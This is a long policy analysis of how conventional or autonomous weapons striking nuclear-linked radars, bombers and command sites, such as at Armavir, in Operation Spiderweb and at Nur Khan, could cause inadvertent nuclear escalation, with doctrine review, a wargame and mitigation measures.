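Limited nuclear use would mean firing one or a few weapons to frighten the opponent into backing down. Acton and colleagues think Russia might do this in extreme circumstances if conventional weapons were hitting its nuclear forces. In a long war, it might do so before any such attacks began, if it became seriously concerned that they were coming. Large-scale nuclear use would be an attempt to disarm the opponent. Acton considers this less likely than a limited strike.

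### What governments have declared

Governments publish some of the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons, but usually keep those conditions vague to make opponents cautious. Russia lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence.

Russia addresses attacks on nuclear command systems quite directly. Under the principles that President Putin approved in June 2020, which CNA translated informally as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), Russia might use nuclear weapons if an enemy's actions affected critically important state or military "objects" whose loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation. The current version, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), keeps this condition but refers to "elements" of critical infrastructure,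 which might describe a single relay station better than "objects" did. However, the two English versions come from different translators, so small differences between them may mean little.

Russia's condition for nuclear use does not depend on the enemy's intent or choice of weapon, so a drone that hit a command post by mistake could meet it, as could a cyberattack. The damage would have to be serious enough to disrupt a nuclear response, and losing one station among dozens probably would not be enough. Even if the condition were met, the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The president may also tell other governments that Russia is ready to use them, which gives Moscow a formal way to threaten nuclear use first.

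Two other changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine in 2024 matter for autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that Russia had previously reserved nuclear use against a conventional attack for cases that threatened "the very existence of the state". The threshold is now a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia also added reliable data on a "massive" launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and similar weapons across its border as a condition for nuclear use. The 2020 version of this condition covered only ballistic missiles. Russia has not defined "massive", so a commander who released thirty autonomous weapons could not know whether the launch would meet the condition. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the revision as an attempt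 to intimidate NATO. It concludes that Russia lowered its declared threshold without making nuclear use in the war with Ukraine more likely.

The United States made a similar threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The first Trump administration said it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks, such as those on nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning systems. It did not commit to a nuclear response. Acton called the threat disproportionate and warned that opponents might dismiss it as bluster.

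The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" but left out the list of examples, and it did not rule out a nuclear response to attacks on command systems. In 2025 SIPRI still counted the United States among the states that reserve the option to use nuclear weapons first against a broad range of nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

North Korea has come closest to promising a nuclear response. Its September 2022 law requires its nuclear forces to strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if a hostile attack endangers their command system. The law does not make clear how much danger is enough, and outsiders do not know whether North Korea has the equipment or standing orders to carry out such a strike. Kim Jong Un may mainly want to deter an attack on his life, but the law contains no exception for an attack that the attacker did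 not intend.

Pakistan has published no full nuclear doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from Khalid Kidwai, who spoke to two Italian researchers in the early 2000s while he ran the organisation that manages the arsenal. He said that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. He did not mention command systems separately. In 2024 he said that Pakistan had no policy against using nuclear weapons first. These statements leave its leaders free to decide how seriously to treat the loss of a command post.

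In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) finds that governments have not thoroughly explored in their national policies the risks of growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. An attacker therefore cannot tell from the published thresholds how a defender would treat damage that the defender accepted was a mistake.

### How launch on warning shortens the time for checking

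Launching on warning lets a state fire its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, but it risks responding to a false alarm. SIPRI says that Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch on warning, although American officials said in 1997 that their forces did not rely on doing so. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all Russian or American.

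Losing a sensor can sharply reduce the time leaders have to decide whether to launch, as a rough calculation shows. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Suppose that satellites report the launch after 3 minutes, that crews need 5 minutes to fire once they receive an order, and that their missiles must leave at least 2 minutes before impact. Leaders then have 20 minutes to check the alarm and decide. If the satellites are not working and ground radars detect the missile only 15 minutes before impact, leaders have 8 minutes. A submarine close to the coast could fire a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, which would leave 2 minutes for a decision even with working satellites.

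These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Acton thinks strikes on warning sensors are more dangerous when the target plans to launch on warning. If China adopted such a plan, he argues, American strikes on its sensors could make Beijing fear losing its missiles unless it used them. If Russia or the United States gave up its plans, strikes on its sensors would be less dangerous.

States that do not depend on a quick launch have more time to decide. SIPRI notes that France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and that India, like China, typically stores its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles fired between them would arrive quickly, leaving less time to decide.

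Even slow autonomous weapons can shorten the time between strikes, because an attacker no longer needs an operator to select each target. A defender that loses ten radars over ten days can investigate each loss, and perhaps send a protest, before the next one. If it loses all ten in an hour, its leaders may have to judge the losses together. The attacker's officers also have less time to notice that something is wrong and call off the remaining weapons.

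The defender could use AI to sort through damage reports faster, but SIPRI considers AI better at assembling data than at working out what an opponent intends. It cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm of an American missile attack. The satellites appeared to show only five missiles, and Petrov thought a real first strike would involve many more. An officer with two minutes to decide might not have time to reason this through.

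### The dispute over "use it or lose it"

Kroenig and Massa (2021) make the most detailed criticism of these arguments in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* They argue that writers on entanglement seldom explain why a leader would choose a nuclear attack, and that most rely on the idea of "use it or lose it", that a state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons would rather fire them first.

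Kroenig and Massa call this a false choice. The defender could negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or put its forces on alert. Starting a nuclear war would nearly always be worse than any of these, because an opponent with surviving nuclear forces could respond with the attack the defender was trying to avoid.

They also doubt that a limited nuclear strike would solve the problem. Such a strike frightens an opponent mainly because more may follow. A state with secure forces can threaten further strikes, but it has no pressing reason to use its weapons early, since they are likely to survive. A state with vulnerable forces would struggle to make the threat believable, and might provoke the opponent into destroying its remaining forces.

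A simple calculation supports much of this. Let *p* be the probability that a disarming attack is coming, *D* the harm it would do, and *R* the harm the defender expects if it uses nuclear weapons first. If waiting does no harm when no attack comes, using nuclear weapons first is the less harmful choice only when *R* < *p* × *D*. If *R* is 90 percent of *D*, the leaders would have to be more than 90 percent sure that the attack was coming. In the earlier Bayesian example, two hits raised the leaders' suspicion from 5 percent to at most 81 percent. They suspected a deliberate campaign against their command sites, which might not lead to a disarming attack.

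The answer changes if the leaders believe limited use could end the war. Suppose they think a single nuclear strike has an even chance of making the attacker stop, with little further harm, and that if it fails, the retaliation would be as bad as the disarming attack. *R* is then half of *D*, and leaders who were 81 percent sure of an attack would prefer to strike. Kroenig and Massa would say that a state with vulnerable forces has no such chance. But to continue the war, the attacker would have to be confident of destroying every remaining weapon, and it might not want to risk losing a city if it was wrong.

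This matters most for small arsenals. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain relatively secure in the near term, while those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Kroenig and Massa accept that nuclear threats, or even nuclear use, might make sense for Kim Jong Un if he faced a full-scale invasion and had nothing left to lose, but they treat this as a separate argument from "use it or lose it". During a war, Kim might not be able to tell the two situations apart, because strikes that cut him off from his forces could look like the start of an invasion.

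They also cite practical obstacles. A defender that detected a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, would have about six minutes to identify it, decide and launch. They wrote that no nuclear-armed state had a plan for automatic or delegated launch that would make this possible. North Korea passed its law on automatic launch the following year. They also said that China lacked a robust warning system, but the Pentagon's more recent assessment contradicts this.

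Kroenig and Massa argue that dual-use systems can make nuclear war less likely, partly because attackers may avoid them. Missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads also give an attacker more targets to find, which makes a disarming strike harder. A state whose position is getting worse might make peace instead of escalating.

Historical evidence of restraint spans many years. Soviet pilots fought types of American bombers that could carry nuclear weapons over Korea while American leaders were making nuclear threats. India used Mirage 2000 aircraft, which can carry nuclear weapons, against Pakistani forces in 1999. The other side did not respond with nuclear weapons in either case. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies destroyed much of Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

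Most of these examples involve bombers and missiles, not the loss of a warning or command system. Iraq is the closest match, but it had no nuclear weapons and faced the threat of nuclear retaliation. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect and that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory. Strikes since 2022 on systems linked to nuclear forces have come somewhat closer to a test, and none has led to nuclear use.

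Acton's argument also depends less on "use it or lose it" than the criticism suggests. Leaders who misinterpret a warning, or who see the damage-limitation window closing, may not fear losing their own weapons. Several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa recommend, such as alerts, missile dispersal and veiled threats, are responses that Acton thinks an opponent could misread. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly cause a nuclear accident. Their case against expecting a sudden, deliberate nuclear attack by the defender is strong, but they do much less to show that the milder responses are safe.

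### Wargames on vulnerable nuclear command

The best experimental evidence on how people respond to a threat to nuclear command comes from a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players in 115 teams, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The players, about 71 percent of them American, came from the military, government, industry and universities. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary state in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour.

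The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Another learned from its intelligence services that the neighbour had such a weapon against it. A third had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The teams planned a response to a mild crisis, and then to a severe one in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

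| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in the mild crisis | Nuclear use in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis, and only 9 percent did in the severe one. In their written plans, no teams gave fear about a vulnerable command system as the reason for nuclear use. Many players whose teams had only the vulnerability said it made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work. These results are evidence against a simple version of crisis instability, especially since the researchers deliberately made the cyber threat stronger than a real one was likely to be.

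The teams that could attack the neighbour's command system were more dangerous. The researchers described the cyber weapon and the vulnerability in equally uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or command system, and 39 of those plans included the cyber weapon. Just over 30 percent of the teams without such a weapon included one in their plans anyway.

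Vulnerability did lead some teams to take a different risk. They let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or after a successful attack on the nuclear command system alone. In the hypothetical war, an order like that could lead to nuclear retaliation for a mistaken strike before the country's leaders had discussed what the attacker intended.

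The game tested cyber threats, so its results may not apply to missiles and drones. The vulnerable teams had heard of a danger but had not suffered any damage, and a destroyed radar with dead operators might make leaders angrier or more frightened. The cyber threat would also have stopped a team from launching its weapons, which gave the team a reason to hold back. A defender that loses a warning station can still fire its missiles but knows less about incoming attacks, so it may not be as cautious. Schneider and colleagues also made the two states equally strong and gave the teams no live opponent, so the game did not test how a small nuclear power would behave against a much larger one.

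Real command systems also differ in how much they depend on any one site. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command or data-processing hubs can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. If the same holds for physical attacks, the defender's reaction would depend heavily on whether the coastal station was one of dozens or the hub through which the others sent their data.

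## Strikes on nuclear-linked radars, bases and command sites, 2022 to 2026

The players in Schneider's wargame had only heard that a neighbour could disrupt their nuclear command system. Since 2022, several governments have had to respond to actual missile and drone strikes on warning radars, nuclear-capable bombers and an air base near a nuclear headquarters. None replied with nuclear weapons. How reassuring this is depends on who attacked, what the weapons damaged and whether a person had chosen the target.

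### India's accidental missile launch, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos missile flew into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's military said the missile was unarmed and had flown 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in less than four minutes. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

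The missile did not select a target, and the Indian government said the launch was accidental. On 11 March, the day after Pakistan's military disclosed the flight, India's defence ministry initially blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, but in August the Indian air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

The BrahMos missile hit no nuclear facility, and analysts generally regard it as a conventional weapon. But Pakistani radar operators could not tell what it was carrying. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return, then held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. Publicly, Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. Pakistani officials also asked why India had taken two days to explain the launch and whether the people handling the missile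 had been under proper control.

India's explanation was unusually easy to believe because the two states were not fighting, and a government that wanted to start a war would be unlikely to begin by sending one unarmed missile towards a small town. Even without seeing a maintenance log, Pakistani leaders could judge that the flight was far more likely to be a mistake than a deliberate attack. In the hypothetical war, the strike on the coastal station would come among dozens of deliberate ones, so it would not stand out as a mistake.

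### Ukraine's attacks on Russian warning radars, May 2024

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar sites that Russia uses to detect incoming ballistic missiles. The first attack, on 22 May, hit Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars there (Liang, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, 2024). The second, on 26 May, reached Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images of Orsk showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar. Journalists who examined one of the images thought its resolution was too low to assess the damage (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024).

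Little is known about how the drones were guided. A radar of this kind stands in a large fixed building, so a drone needs only coordinates to find it. People evidently chose both sites, since an unnamed Ukrainian intelligence source gave Reuters a reason for striking them. The source said the radars "monitor the actions of the Ukrainian security and defense forces" in southern Ukraine.

If that was the reason, the strikes were incidental attacks, aimed at a conventional function of equipment that also served nuclear warning. Acton doubted that the radars had much conventional function. Liang reported his calculations that the Armavir radar could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles fired at a narrow area that includes Crimea, but would detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China. An American official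 told the Washington Post that neither site had supported Russia's war.

Ukraine had a recent reason to worry about Armavir. In April it had begun firing American ballistic missiles with a range of 300 kilometres, starting with an airfield in Crimea. The physicist Theodore Postol argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* that even these missiles fly too low for the radars to detect reliably. Ukraine's stated reason for the strikes is therefore weak for Armavir and weaker for Orsk, although its planners may have believed it.

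Armavir's nuclear function is much clearer. Postol considers a missile that a submarine fires at Moscow from the south and that takes 18 to 19 minutes to arrive. Russia would detect it after about six minutes if Armavir were working. Otherwise, radars near Moscow would detect it after eight or nine, leaving Russian leaders six or seven minutes at most to decide what to do. The loss of coverage might also make it harder to rule out a false alarm, according to TWZ's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024).

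Russia reacted slowly in public. On 25 May Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, became the first official figure to acknowledge the attacks and speculated that the United States might have known about or even directed them. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to stop Ukraine. By then American officials had told Ukraine that they were also worried, partly because Russia might think someone was trying to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

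Russia was also holding an exercise with tactical nuclear weapons in the military district that borders Ukraine. The exercise began the day before the Armavir attack, and the defence ministry had announced it earlier in May, so it was not a response to the attack. But the two were so close in time that a government watching its opponent during a crisis could easily mistake such an exercise for a response.

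The extent of the damage is still disputed. Postol wrote that the attack immediately shut down both Armavir radars, and photographs from the ground appeared to show severe damage to both buildings. Satellite images confirm damage to only one. Outsiders do not know how long the site was out of service.

The Russian contribution to *Entanglement* warned in 2017 that the destruction of ground radars might substitute for confirmation of a nuclear attack. The Armavir strike in May 2024 only partly tested this, because the scenario assumed that Russia had already lost its warning satellites and begun preparing its missiles. At Armavir, Russia lost part of one radar site, and no missiles arrived in the hours that followed.

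### The fighting between India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's radars and air bases. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck what it described as terrorist camps. The fighting lasted four days.

On 8 May the Indian government said its forces had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan and neutralised an air-defence system at Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian Harops. The Harop usually has an operator, but India also owns the autonomous Harpy. Neither government has published enough to show how autonomously the weapons operated, though India clearly intended to destroy radars.

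Two days later, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani bases, including Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi. Nur Khan mainly houses transport and refuelling aircraft, and it is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India struck the base deliberately, but neither government has said that a missile hit the headquarters.

It is disputed whether India meant the location of the Nur Khan strike as a message. A former American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the destruction of its nuclear command authority, and that Pakistan could have interpreted the strike as a warning that India was able to destroy it. India described its strikes as attacks on conventional military targets. Nur Khan would have been an attractive target even if the nuclear headquarters had been in another city.

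There is no public evidence that Pakistan lost a nuclear warning or command function. But Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had about 30 seconds to decide whether a BrahMos heading for Nur Khan had a nuclear warhead. A BrahMos travels at nearly a kilometre a second, so he was probably describing the last 30 kilometres of its flight. Sanaullah is a politician with a motive to make India look reckless, but the distances make a very short decision time plausible.

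Pakistan fired conventional missiles and drones at Indian bases on 10 May 2025. Reports that day said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister then denied that a meeting had taken place or was planned. The conflicting accounts may reflect a deliberate nuclear signal that the government softened once others had noticed it, or simply confusion. A ceasefire began that evening.

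Rumours also spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. A missile could still have landed nearby without causing a leak. Such rumours could quickly put a state under public pressure to respond to an attack that may not have happened.

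### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

Three weeks after that ceasefire, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked aircraft belonging to Russia's nuclear forces in an operation it called Spiderweb. Its security service, the SBU, smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them at four air bases from lorries parked nearby.

Ukraine said that it had hit 41 aircraft, and President Volodymyr Zelensky put the damage at 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. Moscow said that only several planes had been hit, according to MCAC's *Ukraine’s drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow*. *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, used satellite images and videos to count the losses at two of the bases. It found eight Tu-95 and three Tu-22M3 bombers destroyed or damaged,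 as well as two A-50s, large radar planes that direct other aircraft.

Accounts of the drones' autonomy conflict. CSIS states that drones "independently located and struck targets" using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft, but gives no source. It also describes them as first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Zelensky said on the day of the attack that there had been as many operators as drones. The SBU later said that software took over some drones when they lost their signal and flew them along planned routes to designated targets.

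The Ukrainian statements describe semi-autonomous weapons, because the software guided the drones to targets that people had already picked. Some drones may still have chosen their own targets. Either way, the drones hit bombers, the type of target people had decided to attack.

The raid reduced Russia's nuclear forces without seriously weakening its ability to retaliate. CSIS reports that bombers account for 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, or about a fifth. Most of the rest are on land-based missiles and submarines. Only some bombers have a nuclear role, and CSIS did not count the Tu-22M3s in the strategic nuclear force. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, puts the confirmed losses at at least seven Tu-95s and does not consider them critical to a retaliatory strike.

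CSIS probably goes too far in holding that the raid met the condition in Russia's doctrine about attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response, because Russia could still have retaliated with nearly all of its missiles and submarines. If the raid did not meet the condition, Russia's restraint does not show that it would ignore an attack that did.

The Russian government said little at first. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, the foreign ministry alleged Western support, and Putin told Trump that Russia would respond. There was no public sign that Russia had changed the readiness of its nuclear forces. Meduza (2025) had told readers not to expect a nuclear strike and noted that Russia had more bombers than it needed for its operations against Ukraine.

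According to Starchak, Russia showed restraint partly because the bombers had in practice become conventional weapons. Russia had used them for years to fire conventional cruise missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s nuclear shield is cracking* (2025), the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Izhak goes further, arguing that Russia made them legitimate military targets by using them in the war. Keith Kellogg, then Trump's envoy for Ukraine, was more worried. In remarks quoted by Dhaka Tribune's *Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation*, he said that any attack on a state's nuclear forces matters less for the damage than for its "psychological impact".

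Starchak also writes that so many bombers were standing in the open because Russian planners had assumed that nobody would risk a nuclear response by attacking them. The failure of that assumption is evidence against the theory that a nuclear role protects conventional equipment. Ukraine had already damaged at least two Tu-95s at Engels air base in 2022, and it had a strong reason to keep striking the bombers despite the nuclear risk because they were regularly attacking it.

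### The Iranian strike on a warning radar in Qatar, February 2026

Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged an AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar, a type the United States uses for nuclear warning. The fixed radar has three antenna faces and can detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometres away. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that Iran hit at least one face on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The Aviationist (2026) places the strike in March, but researchers at the Middlebury Institute had satellite images of the damage by 3 March, which fits the earlier date.

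It is not publicly known whether a missile or a drone hit the radar. Either could have flown to preset coordinates, because the radar cannot move. The attack was almost certainly deliberate. Iran struck several missile-defence radars in the region during the war's first week, including an American one in Jordan that a drone reportedly destroyed. Each loss made later Iranian missiles harder to intercept.

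Iran's attack on the radar in Qatar is very close to an incidental attack. Iran had an obvious conventional reason to hit the radar, and related radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain give warning of nuclear attack. It is unclear how far the American nuclear warning system relied on the radar in Qatar. Qatar owns it, as part of a package that the US government valued at $1.1 billion in 2013, and its main task is to protect the Gulf. TWZ reports that the US government also considers it a key part of America's global missile defences. A radar in the Gulf presumably matters less for defending American cities than the radars in Greenland and the United States.

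Neither government had officially commented on the damage by mid-April, according to The Aviationist. Photographs published that month showed burnt components and wiring, but not whether the radar still worked or how long repairs would take. Other sensors in the region could partly cover the gap.

The strike resembles Acton's example of a Russian attack on American warning sensors during a war in Europe. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strike could not make Washington suspect that a nuclear attack was coming. If Russia or China had damaged that radar during a war, American officials would have had to consider whether the attacker was preparing a nuclear attack.

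Another Iranian strike on the same day shows how hard it is to identify this equipment from outside. A video showed a drone flying into a large white dome at the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and observers reported the loss of a missile-defence radar. Satellite images later indicated that the damaged equipment was probably satellite communication terminals, which often sit under similar domes. The observers made this mistake even though they could replay the video. A camera-guided weapon looking for radars could make it too, with only seconds to decide and nobody to correct it.

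### Ukrainian strikes in 2026

Ukraine continued to attack sites connected with Russia's nuclear forces in 2026. In February it fired cruise missiles at the Votkinsk plant, more than 1,400 kilometres from Ukraine (Oelofse, 2026, *Ukraine strikes missile plant deep inside Russia*). The plant makes both the Iskander missiles that Russia regularly fires at Ukraine and intercontinental missiles that carry nuclear warheads, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine confirms Flamingo strike on key Russian ballistic missile factory*. Ukraine's General Staff said the strike destroyed one workshop (Hromadske, *Ukraine's General Staff verifies Flamingo hit on Russia's Votkinsk plant workshop*).

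The Votkinsk strike deliberately targeted a factory that supplies both nuclear and conventional forces. It could slow the replacement of Russian missiles over months or years, but it did not reduce Russia's warning of an attack or cut communications with missile crews, so it created none of the time pressure that makes the loss of a radar dangerous. Ukrainian drones also attacked an airfield at Taganrog that year. Komersant's *One Year After “The Web”* singles out the Tu-142 anti-submarine aircraft there.

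The strikes most like the one in the hypothetical war attracted less attention because they hit ordinary air-defence radars. In September a Hornet drone hit a Russian radar, probably a Nebo-M worth about $100 million, 120 kilometres behind the front, according to Stanovych's *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar* (2026). A Ukrainian officer said the strike was part of an effort to deprive Russian forces of radar. In November drones hit three radars that protected the port of Ust-Luga, near St Petersburg, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026).

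These strikes have an obvious conventional purpose. An outsider cannot tell whether any of the radars also sent data to Russia's nuclear warning network, and Ukraine may not know either. This uncertainty matters in practice because there are so many strikes. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Around 4,000 Ukrainian drone strikes recorded on Russian territory in 2025* (2025) counted about 4,000 strikes that Russian defences failed to intercept that year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly hitting a dual-use system, as in the earlier illustration, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such hit in the year would be 33 percent.

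Some Russian politicians already see a nuclear purpose behind the drone campaign. In July 2026 Alexei Zhuravlyov, first deputy chairman of the defence committee in Russia's lower house, told the state broadcaster Vesti that Ukraine was testing its drones so that it could eventually strike Russia's nuclear forces. Zhuravlyov does not command those forces, and he may have been speaking for effect. But a single mistaken hit could convince military leaders that he was right, and they would then be more suspicious when the next warning radar failed.

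### How much the restraint proves

The record is evidence against the simplest fear, that a strike on nuclear-linked equipment will quickly bring a nuclear response. Russia lost part of a strategic warning site and later a number of nuclear-capable bombers. Its published doctrine gave it grounds to threaten nuclear use after at least the first attack, but it only issued warnings. Pakistan used conventional weapons to respond to missile strikes near its nuclear headquarters.

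The comparison below shows why this evidence does not transfer easily to the hypothetical war.

| Case | Attacker and owner both nuclear-armed | Strike deliberate | Nuclear link of what was hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | Yes | No | None |
| Armavir and Orsk, 2024 | No | Yes | Strategic warning radars |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Air bases, one near the nuclear headquarters |
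| Spiderweb, 2025 | No | Yes | Nuclear-capable bombers |
| Qatar, 2026 | No | Yes | Missile-warning radar with an uncertain nuclear role |
| Hypothetical coastal strike | Yes | No | Station that feeds nuclear warning |

None of the real cases matches the hypothetical strike in all three respects. Even if they did, five cases would be too few to rule out a large risk. Suppose that every such strike had the same independent chance *q* of leading to nuclear use. The chance of seeing no nuclear use in five cases would be (1 − *q*)^5, which stays above 5 percent until *q* reaches about 45 percent. The record is therefore statistically compatible with a risk that no government would accept. Thirty comparable cases without nuclear use would lower the 45 percent limit to about 10 percent.

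The attackers' lack of nuclear weapons probably explains much of the restraint. Acton's pathways mostly require an opponent that could follow a conventional strike with a nuclear one, or destroy so much of a state's arsenal that it could barely retaliate. Ukraine and Iran could do neither. Russia did accuse the United States, a nuclear power, of helping Ukraine, and that seems to have affected its reaction. CSIS finds that Moscow said little when Ukraine used its own drones, even against nuclear-capable aircraft, and reacted more strongly when it perceived Western support.

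Russia's reaction in November 2024 fits this pattern. After Ukraine used Western missiles against conventional targets in Russia, Moscow fired an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, at Ukraine. It sent no such signal in the days after Spiderweb, when Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear bombers. Moscow apparently cared more about the suspected sponsor than the target. This is consistent with the view in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) that Russia's nuclear signals during the war have mainly been meant to keep the United States and NATO out of it. In a war between two nuclear powers, the attacker and the suspected sponsor would be the same state.

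The outcomes of deliberate strikes probably also make mistaken ones look safer than they are, because deliberate strikes are mostly attacks that somebody expected to carry out without severe retaliation. Before Spiderweb, Ukrainian leaders had 18 months to consider how Russia might react, and they went ahead because they thought the risk worth taking. They may have rejected other targets as too dangerous. An autonomous weapon could hit a warning station by mistake without anyone having weighed the risk of that strike.

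The record also has a smaller survivorship bias. Any list of strikes will include only wars that did not become large nuclear wars, because after such a war few people would be left to compile one. A limited nuclear strike would have left plenty of witnesses, so its absence from the record is real evidence.

Critics of Ukraine's strikes attribute the outcome to luck. Bivens (2026), in *Ukraine and Our Wildly Reckless Flirtation With a Nuclear War*, points out that attackers in wargames often blind warning radars just before a nuclear first strike, and calls it "wildly reckless" to hit such radars when they had little bearing on the war. He counts the alleged attack on Valdai as a further escalation. He also asserts that the CIA guided these operations, but does not prove it. His argument is strongest for Orsk, where the military gain was negligible by Acton's calculations, and weaker for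 the bombers, which Russia was using to kill Ukrainians.

Restraint after a strike can also make later strikes more likely. Ukraine hit bombers at Engels in 2022, early-warning radars in 2024 and four bomber bases in 2025, and each time the lack of a severe response gave it less reason to hold back. Starchak warns that similar operations may target submarines in port. Other states have also watched these strikes, and a commander who concludes from them that nuclear-linked targets are safe to hit may make less effort to identify which radars an autonomous weapon should avoid.

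None of these strikes is a confirmed case of an autonomous weapon hitting a nuclear command system by mistake. The BrahMos launch was an accident, but the missile did not select its own target or hit a nuclear site. Spiderweb may have involved some autonomous targeting, but the drones hit their intended targets. A mistaken strike of this kind could have happened without becoming public, because a radar's owner would not want to reveal its nuclear role and the attacker might never learn of it.

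The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan comes closest to the hypothetical war, because it is the only case here in which one nuclear-armed state deliberately destroyed another's air-defence radars. India did so partly with loitering munitions that could have been given more autonomy in selecting targets. The damage at Armavir is a closer match, since a strategic warning radar went out of service, but Russia had no reason to think that Ukraine was about to launch a nuclear attack, while Pakistan could not be as sure about India. For the May fighting to have become the hypothetical war, a drone hunting ordinary radars would have had to hit one that also served Pakistan's nuclear forces, without anyone in India knowing. Pakistan's leaders would then have had to interpret that loss within hours of missiles landing beside their nuclear headquarters.

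## How the mistaken strike can be prevented

The attacker in the hypothetical war could have kept its weapons away from the coastal station in several ways, some of them cheap. Better testing, tighter limits or an operator might have prevented an accidental strike, but most of these precautions would have made no difference to an inadvertent one.

### Limits on the weapon and the mission

| Measure | Error it can prevent | What it leaves open |
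|---|---|---|
| No-strike list stored in the weapon | A hit on a fixed site whose nuclear role the attacker knows | Unknown, mobile or wrongly mapped sites |
| Limits on area and time | A hit outside the area that planners have studied, or after their information has gone stale | Dual-use systems inside the area |
| Narrower target class | A hit on a similar but unintended type | Identical radars that serve different users |
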